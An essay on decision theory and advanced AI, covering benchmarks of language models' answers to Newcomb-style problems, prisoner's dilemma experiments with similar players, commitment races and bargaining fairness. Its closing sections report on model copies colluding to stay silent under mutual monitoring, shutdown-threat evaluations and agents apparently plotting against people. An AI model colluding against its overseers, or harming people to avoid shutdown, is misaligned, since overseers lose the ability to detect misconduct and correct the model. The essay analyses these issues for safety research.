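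The second test in the index checks whether a model's answers are consistent. Researchers might ask a model for the probability that some claim is true, and separately for the probability that this claim and another are both true. The second figure should never be higher than the first. A person can catch this mistake without knowing whether either claim is true, which makes the test a useful check on an AI that knows more than she does. But a model can apply either CDT or EDT consistently, so a perfect score would not show which one to use.

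### Questions with agreed answers and questions without

The third test, DTBench, comes from a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. Epoch AI counts 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions in it, mostly about agents that face accurate predictors or copies of themselves. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. For instance, an agent following CDT would defect in the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, whatever you think of CDT. The other 130 questions test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. Epoch AI does not score these because they have no objectively correct answers.

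Models answer nearly all of the benchmark's capability questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, while random guessing would get 40%. Such a model can explain very well what each theory implies. But a person who wanted to know which theory to adopt would need an answer to the attitude questions, and the benchmark has no answer key for those.

Models do show a pattern in their attitudes. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* summarises the results from 2024: models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to take one box, and so were models that did better on general tests. In June 2025, another informal test found that every model it covered took one box. *Every Major LLM* repeated the exercise with models from early 2026, and its title sums up their answers. They took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to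 smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which is the combination that FDT recommends. ("Thirder" refers to their answer to a puzzle about probability called Sleeping Beauty.)

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. The correlation between capability on DTBench and rejecting CDT's answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and about 0.8 among all the models tested. Most of the attitude questions do not distinguish EDT from FDT, and models that have to name a theory typically prefer FDT or a close relative.

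One possible explanation is that anyone who understands these problems well enough will reject CDT, in which case the models' growing agreement would be evidence about the right answer. Another is that newer models trained on more text by people who reject CDT, such as users of the online forum LessWrong, or on the output of other models that had. Both explanations predict the correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't show which is correct. Most specialists in decision theory still take two boxes, as CDT recommends, and they presumably understand the problem too.

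A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default wording and one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. There is no more reason to treat one answer as the model's real view than the other.

A model's answers to some attitude questions are hard to interpret even when they are consistent. In one question, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does, and the model must say whether the assistant is obliged to warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could also answer "no", perhaps because they don't think the difference is worth a warning.

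### How models treat players who resemble them

How a model plays a game may be a better guide to its decision theory. Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in the prisoner's dilemma, using the same payoffs as in the copy case. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten responses at each level.

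When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they did, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, then steadily less until it always defected at 100%. GPT-4o was fairly random throughout.

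Many of the models calculated an expected value, but the result depended on what they took "60% similar" to mean. Most often they assumed that the other player would make the same choice 60% of the time and otherwise defect. Then:

- cooperate: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- defect: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1

In a few examples, a model assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is now worth more:

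- defect: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

Cooperation is the better choice above 50% similarity on the first reading and above 75% on the second. Two models could therefore both follow EDT, make no arithmetic mistakes and still disagree at 60%. A person checking their work would have to notice which reading each model had assumed and decide whether it was reasonable. Kundu and colleagues had already rewritten their instructions because models had interpreted an earlier version in at least three incompatible ways.

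Most of the models responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 6, cooperating was the better choice above 20% similarity under the first calculation. With rewards of 10 and 11, that threshold fell to 10%. In these versions, three of the five retested models cooperated almost all the time once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%.

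Other choices the models made were mistakes under any of the theories. The researchers told models that the similarity score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls that had nothing to do with either player. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that the score was meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. CDT recommends defecting whatever the score. EDT also recommends defecting here, because matching coin tosses are no evidence about what the other player will choose.

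Gemma's choice also depended on the wording. It cooperated when told the other player was 80% similar, but defected when told the player was 20% different. Because the two descriptions are equivalent, people can reject this pair of answers without knowing which one is right.

They can't reject GPT-5.4 mini's answer so easily. Even at 100% similarity, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and that both players would therefore defect. An agent following CDT would agree. Kundu and colleagues also developed a mathematical account of how players should respond to similarity, which fits much of the models' behaviour. They say they are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow this account, because it requires some EDT-style reasoning.

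They also tested similarity scores based on the models' real answers. For one set, they gave the models 150 questions from Oesterheld's dataset and counted how often each pair gave the same answer. They then told the models their scores and had them play. The average payoff was 1.43, where 1 would mean that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated. The average was 1.71 with scores from a personality test and 1.73 with scores from a set of moral dilemmas.

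This does not mean the models thought personality was a better guide to the other player's choice. They behaved in much the same way when the researchers presented the same scores as coming from different tests, though scores supposedly based on the decision theory questions led to cooperation slightly earlier than scores from most other tests. One test measured everyday interests, such as how much the model would like to drive a bus. An agent that reasoned well about similarity would give such a test much less weight.

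The experiments used fairly cheap models, mostly at low reasoning effort, so stronger models might make fewer of these mistakes. At higher reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from defecting to cooperating at about 50%, as the first calculation implies. But as models stop making choices that are wrong under every theory, people will have fewer easy cases to judge them by, and the remaining disagreements will be like the one over GPT-5.4 mini.

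### A parody with a serious problem

In April 2025, a parody called *VDT* claimed to solve decision theory. VDT, short for "vibe decision theory", recommends whichever action Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates as having "the best vibes". The author tried it on a list of standard problems and reported that Claude gave the reasonable answer every time, though the prompt needed some changes to stop it refusing or being silly.

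VDT, the joke decision theory of asking Claude what to do, is better than it looks because its rule is exact. One commenter pointed out that asking Claude is a well-defined decision theory, though less elegant than its rivals, and asked what use the elegant ones are if Claude fits our intuitions better. VDT also avoids a problem that blocks the logical theories, which is how to explain what would happen if the agent did something else. But it defines only what Claude would answer, not what would make that answer right.

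The author also had to decide which answers were reasonable, and readers did not all agree. In one of the problems, called the Bomb, you choose between two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box contains a bomb if a predictor expected you to take the right-hand one. She has left a note saying that she expected you to take the right-hand box and that the bomb is in the left-hand one. Under FDT you should take the left-hand box, because a predictor who foresaw that choice would not have put a bomb in it. One commenter thought people should probably design AIs to choose the left-hand box, while another couldn't see why anyone would want that. Someone else said the list had convinced him that FDT was perfect, because he agreed with all its decisions.

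Another commenter distinguished two purposes of decision theory. One is to find out what seems right in simple cases and apply it to similar cases in real life. The other is to work out why one action is better than another, so that the reasons can correct those first impressions. Asking Claude might help with the first, but it does not help with the second unless people have evidence that Claude's reasons are good. Without that evidence, asking may only reinforce what they already thought.

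This objection also applies to much more capable models. Suppose a superintelligent AI answered a hundred decision problems and people liked every answer. They would know that the AI could predict their intuitions, but not whether it had found a good theory, learned to please them, or both. An answer they disliked might be more informative if the AI's argument for it changed their minds and they still accepted the argument after hearing the best replies.

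### Research that a machine can check

AI does better at research in fields where progress is easy to check. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 risk report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR noted accounts of AI agents doing exceptionally well on problems where verifying progress and trying many approaches takes few resources, but found that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Decision theory needs both work that is easy to check and work that depends on judgement, since it includes theorems as well as disputes about what the theorems should be about.

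Mathematics is the clearest example of checkable work. If an AI writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, people can trust the proof without trusting the AI, as long as they have carefully read the definitions and the theorem statement. But Lean cannot check whether a definition of logical counterfactuals captures what people mean by "what would happen if".

Experts can sometimes judge work that no program can check. If an AI tackled a question that a research team had already answered in an unpublished paper, the team could reject its result even if all the engineering was sound, because they would know what a good answer looked like.

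People judging a decision theory would not have this advantage. A decision theorist could compare the AI's theory only with theories she already considers incomplete. If the AI's theory implied that an agent should leave $1,000 behind in a transparent box, she might reject the theory for that reason or decide that the case is not a good test. A Lean proof would confirm that the theory has this consequence, but she would still have to decide whether it is a flaw.

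## How much must be settled before the handover, and what a mistake would cost

If people cannot rule out a flaw in an AI's decision theory, it matters a great deal whether they could fix it once it showed up. Suppose an AI advises its owners to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they later conclude that the advice was bad. They have lost money, but they can change the advice for next time. A faulty proof does even less harm, because they can throw it away.

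Other mistakes would remain even if the AI were later convinced that it had reasoned badly. It might rewrite its code so that it can never accept less than a certain share of anything, or sign control of a company over to a blackmailer. Even if people replace its decision theory, someone with a backup of the old code may keep making threats that the old version would have given in to.

People are partly safe from such mistakes because they are bad at binding themselves. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily could not have gone through with it. He once resolved to be "updateless", meaning that he would follow the policy he would have chosen before learning anything, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it. An AI could bind itself to such a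 resolution by editing its own program.

### Racing to commit

Suppose two AIs have $10 to divide. Each names an amount, as in Slepnev's game. If the amounts add up to $10 or less, each gets what it named, and otherwise neither gets anything. Before the talks, either AI can bind itself to demand $9. If the other has not bound itself, it will settle for $1, because $1 is better than nothing. If neither has, they split the money evenly. One AI's winnings are then:

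| | Other AI waits | Other AI commits to $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Wait | $5 | $1 |

Let q be the chance that the other AI waits. Committing is worth 9q, and waiting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, so committing is better whenever q is above one fifth. If each AI thinks the other's chance of waiting is above one fifth, both commit and get nothing.

If both AIs commit with the same probability, that probability must be 80% for neither to gain by changing it. Both then commit 64% of the time, and each earns $1.80 on average, whereas each would have earned $5 if both had waited.

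This is a commitment race. Kokotajlo expects such races between agents that look only at the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten others whenever a threat would work and give in to any threat they believe.

Kokotajlo argues that even clever AIs might commit to something before thinking carefully, because each gains by committing before the others do, even though they would be better off if they all thought for longer. Here, an AI commits before another if it decides without having learned what the other has committed to, regardless of which decision came earlier in time.

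Dai worries about an AI that simulates another agent for too long. Suppose the AI can run its rival's program. If the AI fixes its own demand at $5 before running the program, a rival that has committed to $9 gets nothing, so a rival that foresees this has no reason to commit. If the AI runs the program first, it will find the commitment and ask for $1. The rival can foresee this too, so it commits. Running the program first costs the AI $4, even though what it learned was true.

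But an AI that decides before looking has to choose its demand while it knows little about bargaining or its rival, so it may make a foolish demand that it can't take back.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that AIs could make firmer commitments and prove them more easily, that some would be harder to retaliate against, and that an AI may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He is not certain that the problem is big. I think his first reply is the strongest, since a threat that cannot be withdrawn gives the other side no reason to wait and see.

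### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get into such a race. His way to avoid it is the rule he suggested for the ultimatum game, under which the responder sometimes turns down an unfair offer. If she thinks that $5 out of $10 is fair, she accepts a smaller offer x with a probability just under:

5 / (10 − x)

If the proposer offers $3, he is trying to keep $7, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/7. He then wins just under $7 × 5/7 = $5 on average, which is less than the $5 he would get by offering half. *Ultimatum Game* rounds the probability down to 70%, which lowers his average to $4.90.

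| Offer | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepted | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $3 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The responder applies the same rule whether the proposer is greedy, has made an honest mistake, or has committed to his offer in advance. Committing in advance doesn't help him, because it doesn't change the chance that she will accept. She also does better than someone who refuses every offer below $5, since she still accepts most offers of $3.

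The rule extends to threats. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, both get −100. They could settle the matter fairly by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each. If one driver instead commits to going straight on, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver's average is then:

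0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

This is less than 2, so he would have done better to toss the coin. But the drivers still crash 3% of the time, so after 23 encounters with such opponents, at least one crash is more likely than not. When only small sums of money are at stake, it is reasonable to accept that risk to discourage threats. If the crash stands for a war between AIs, even one refusal could be a disaster.

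### What counts as fair

The rule covers how to respond to an unfair offer, but somebody still has to decide which offers are unfair. Suppose two AIs are dividing $10 and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could get, which is $10 for the first AI and $5 for the second, so they receive $6.67 and $3.33.

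Each solution follows from plausible principles. But if each AI has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67 and both get nothing. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs commit to punishing bullies severely, but each uses a different solution to define bullying. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

Randomised refusal would soften this. If the first AI asked for $6.67, the second would accept with a probability just under 75% (5/6.67). It would still refuse about a quarter of the time, even though both AIs were trying to be fair.

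An earlier version of the idea, which doesn't rely on chance, appears in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013). It suggests accepting some unfair bargains as long as both sides do worse than under the fair one. Suppose you think that 12 points each is fair, while the other agent thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. Without a deal, you both get 8. If you accepted 11, the other agent would get 13 and be rewarded for its idea of fairness. You can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for it, because it could have had 12 by agreeing with you.

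Yudkowsky has to ask his readers to assume a "magical" definition of a fair outcome because different agents' utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices, so there is no obvious sense in which 12 points for one agent equal 12 points for another.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that refusing unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness would not solve the problem even if everyone agreed on what was fair. The rule works if nearly all agents adopt it, or if the other side adapts its demand to your rule. But you chose your rule without regard to the other side's demand, so that nobody could exploit you. The other side may likewise choose its demand without regard to your rule, expecting most of the agents it meets to give in.

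*Ultimatum Game* shows that a few soft responders can make low offers profitable. Suppose most responders accept $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%, but soft responders accept it with a probability of 90%. A proposer who offers $3 earns $4.90 on average from the first group and $6.30 from the second. If a share d of responders are soft, he earns 4.90 + 1.40d dollars on average, which is more than the $5 he would keep from an even split once d exceeds 1/14. Everyone else will then also receive more offers of $3, and refuse many of them.

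DiGiovanni doubts Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure for a different reason. He imagines a friendly AI bargaining with one that wants only paperclips. The paperclip AI might expect that agreeing to the procedure would give the friendly AI less to fear from a clash, and so lead it to ask for more. If the paperclip AI also thinks the friendly AI would back down without the procedure, it will refuse. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks people are too confident about this.

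*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, shows how quickly such confidence can fade. It originally proposed that an AI could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might stop two slightly overlapping demands from leading to disaster.

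Dai is not sure that a good solution to commitment races exists even in theory. He has thought about them on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he says that others have got stuck at roughly the same point. He suggests the answer may just be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky replied that he had only been describing what a solution should look like, and agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to solve.

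### The case for settling little

Cohen estimated that an aligned superintelligence following CDT would succeed more than 99% of the time. He used this estimate partly to argue that researchers should move from decision theory to problems such as how an AI can have goals about the world itself and not just about what its sensors report. He would be surprised if anyone built an aligned AI without solving those problems.

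If his figure is right, perfecting the AI's decision theory could raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Work that cut some other risk from 20% to 18% would help more. But the figure is his personal judgement, and it depends on his assumption that such an AI could prevent any serious rival from appearing.

Yudkowsky's own plan for a first powerful AI did not require a finished decision theory either. He thought it should do one limited job, which was to keep the world from being destroyed by the next AI, built perhaps three months later by people who had not aligned it. He allowed that such an AI could plausibly use CDT, provided that:

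- it thought only about things fairly near in space, time and probability
- it was not superintelligent in every field
- it could not freely modify itself and so escape these limits

He still wanted its builders to understand the logical theories so they would know which limits to impose. A programmer who had never heard of Retro Blackmail, for example, would not know to keep the AI from reasoning about people who might hold its old code.

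Yudkowsky also argued more generally that people should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the program they write. He gave the example of two methods of sorting a list, quicksort and mergesort, of which quicksort is harder to get right. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, and would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because she thought it was the best method she could grasp.

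This is good advice, but following it doesn't require solving decision theory. Builders could learn how CDT fails from cases researchers have already worked out. One participant in the discussion of Tyre's question similarly argued that people need facts about how the existing theories behave, not a better theory, to predict what AIs will do. Another replied that even very capable people often disagree about these supposedly basic facts.

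Paul Christiano has given perhaps the strongest reason not to hurry. In an exchange with Dai, he guessed that people and their AIs could do many centuries' worth of thinking, at humanity's present rate, before they needed to get such philosophical questions right. He assumed that a mistake would not be astronomically harmful until someone gave an argument that it would be, and he could not think of any critical choice likely to come early. He thought that failing to make AIs do what people want was a more urgent danger, with higher stakes.

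Christiano called this "a pretty wild guess". He also expected that a philosophical mistake would eventually become catastrophic, perhaps because of new technology. He equated 200 years of such thinking with 5 to 10 doublings of the economy, which would make the economy 32 to 1,024 times its present size.

Dai doubted the costly mistakes were far off. He suggested that countries may have built large nuclear arsenals partly because they answered a philosophical question wrongly, such as how much to care about distant strangers and future people. Christiano thought better philosophy would have reduced the danger only slightly, and that peace and stability mattered far more. Dai also asked what would happen if a new technology let one group reshape the future according to its own beliefs before everyone else had finished thinking.

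If AIs did 1,000 times as much thinking in a year as humanity does now, they would get through two centuries' worth in 73 days, which would be plenty of time to study the smoking lesion. But commitment races may involve the early critical choice that Christiano could not find, because an AI in such a race has a reason to stop thinking long before it has used the time available.

### Acting while the question is open

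People who postpone decision theory still have to give the AI some rule to act on in the meantime. If a rival offers it $3 out of $10 and wants an answer today, letting the offer lapse amounts to refusing it. If the AI announced that it would study bargaining before making any demands, the rival would know it was waiting. In the table of winnings above, the rival's estimate of q would then rise to nearly 1, and committing to $9 would look almost certain to pay.

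Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could postpone only some of its thinking. It would study bargaining in general, but avoid working out what any particular rival might commit to until it had adopted a good strategy. This would deal with Dai's example, because learning about the rival's commitment weakens the AI there. But the builders would have to include this restraint from the beginning, and the AI would need to recognise a dangerous line of thought without following it very far.

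DiGiovanni would mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs. He thinks people should focus on ensuring that safeguards called safe Pareto improvements are in place before it is too late. With these safeguards, both sides bargain as they would have anyway, but agree to make any clash less destructive. For example, two AIs bargaining over $10 might agree that if their demands clash, they will lose $8 and share the remaining $2 instead of losing everything.

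Both AIs gain from this agreement as long as neither demands more because a clash has become less harmful. So each has to show that it is making the same demand it would have made without the agreement. Stating that condition exactly requires saying what a program would have done in a situation it is not in. This is the problem of counterfactuals, one of those that people had hoped to leave to the AI.

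An instruction to think again later can also go wrong. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted, and defines "wiser" in terms of its current method of assigning probabilities. If it later discovers a better method, the commitment still ties it to the old one.

DiGiovanni accepts that people can safely defer some of these questions, but fewer than is often supposed. Being good at solving problems alone does not make an AI good at bargaining, because what works depends on whom it is bargaining with. He also points out that the people in charge may themselves make bad decisions about commitments and build them into early AIs. A company could do this without discussing decision theory, for instance by training an AI to carry out every threat it makes.

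### What the laboratories plan

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). Such a system would be hard to fit within Yudkowsky's limits for a bounded-task AI. If its work includes designing its successors, a ban on modifying itself would not stop it from passing on its decision rule or choosing a different one for them.

AI companies have published little about this. Dai wrote that he could not recall any official paper, blog post, CEO essay or other communication from a major AI company that mentioned decision theory in connection with safety. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 does report models' attitudes to evidential decision theory, but it does not establish which attitudes an AI should have. Carlsmith's warning about decision theory was his own view, not Anthropic's.

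Someone who talks to safety researchers at these companies told Dai that the subject comes up fairly often in private, mainly because copies of a model might collude. Suppose a company uses one copy to check another's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. If the payoffs match those of the copy prisoner's dilemma, with silence as cooperation, two CDT agents report each other, while two agents following EDT or a logical theory both stay silent and the company learns nothing. A decision theory that serves the AIs better may therefore make them harder to supervise.

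Dai considers the risk of collusion more peripheral than the concern Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong had. As he describes it, they thought people had to solve decision theory fully before building a superintelligent AI, because the AI might otherwise give in to a threat, get caught in a commitment race or fail to cooperate with other AIs. But the risk of collusion gives companies a practical reason to find out which theory their models follow, even if they have no view on which theory is right.

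In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, described how the company tests whether its models behave well. One AI tries to lure the model into misbehaving, for instance by saying it will soon be shut down unless it harms people. A second AI then grades the model's behaviour. Leike called this method very imperfect but the best available. He also reported that fairly simple training had cut one kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

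Dai contrasted this with reports from the following month that some AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AIs, appeared to be plotting against people. The blogger Scott Alexander thought they might only be playing a role. Dai doubted this and took the episode as a sign that the companies' training does not hold up well in unfamiliar situations.

A commitment race would also be an unfamiliar situation, and it would be harder to audit. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should not harm people to avoid being shut down, so a grader can recognise that failure. If a model commits to refusing any offer below $5, a grader can record the commitment but cannot call it a mistake unless somebody has first decided which commitments a model should make.
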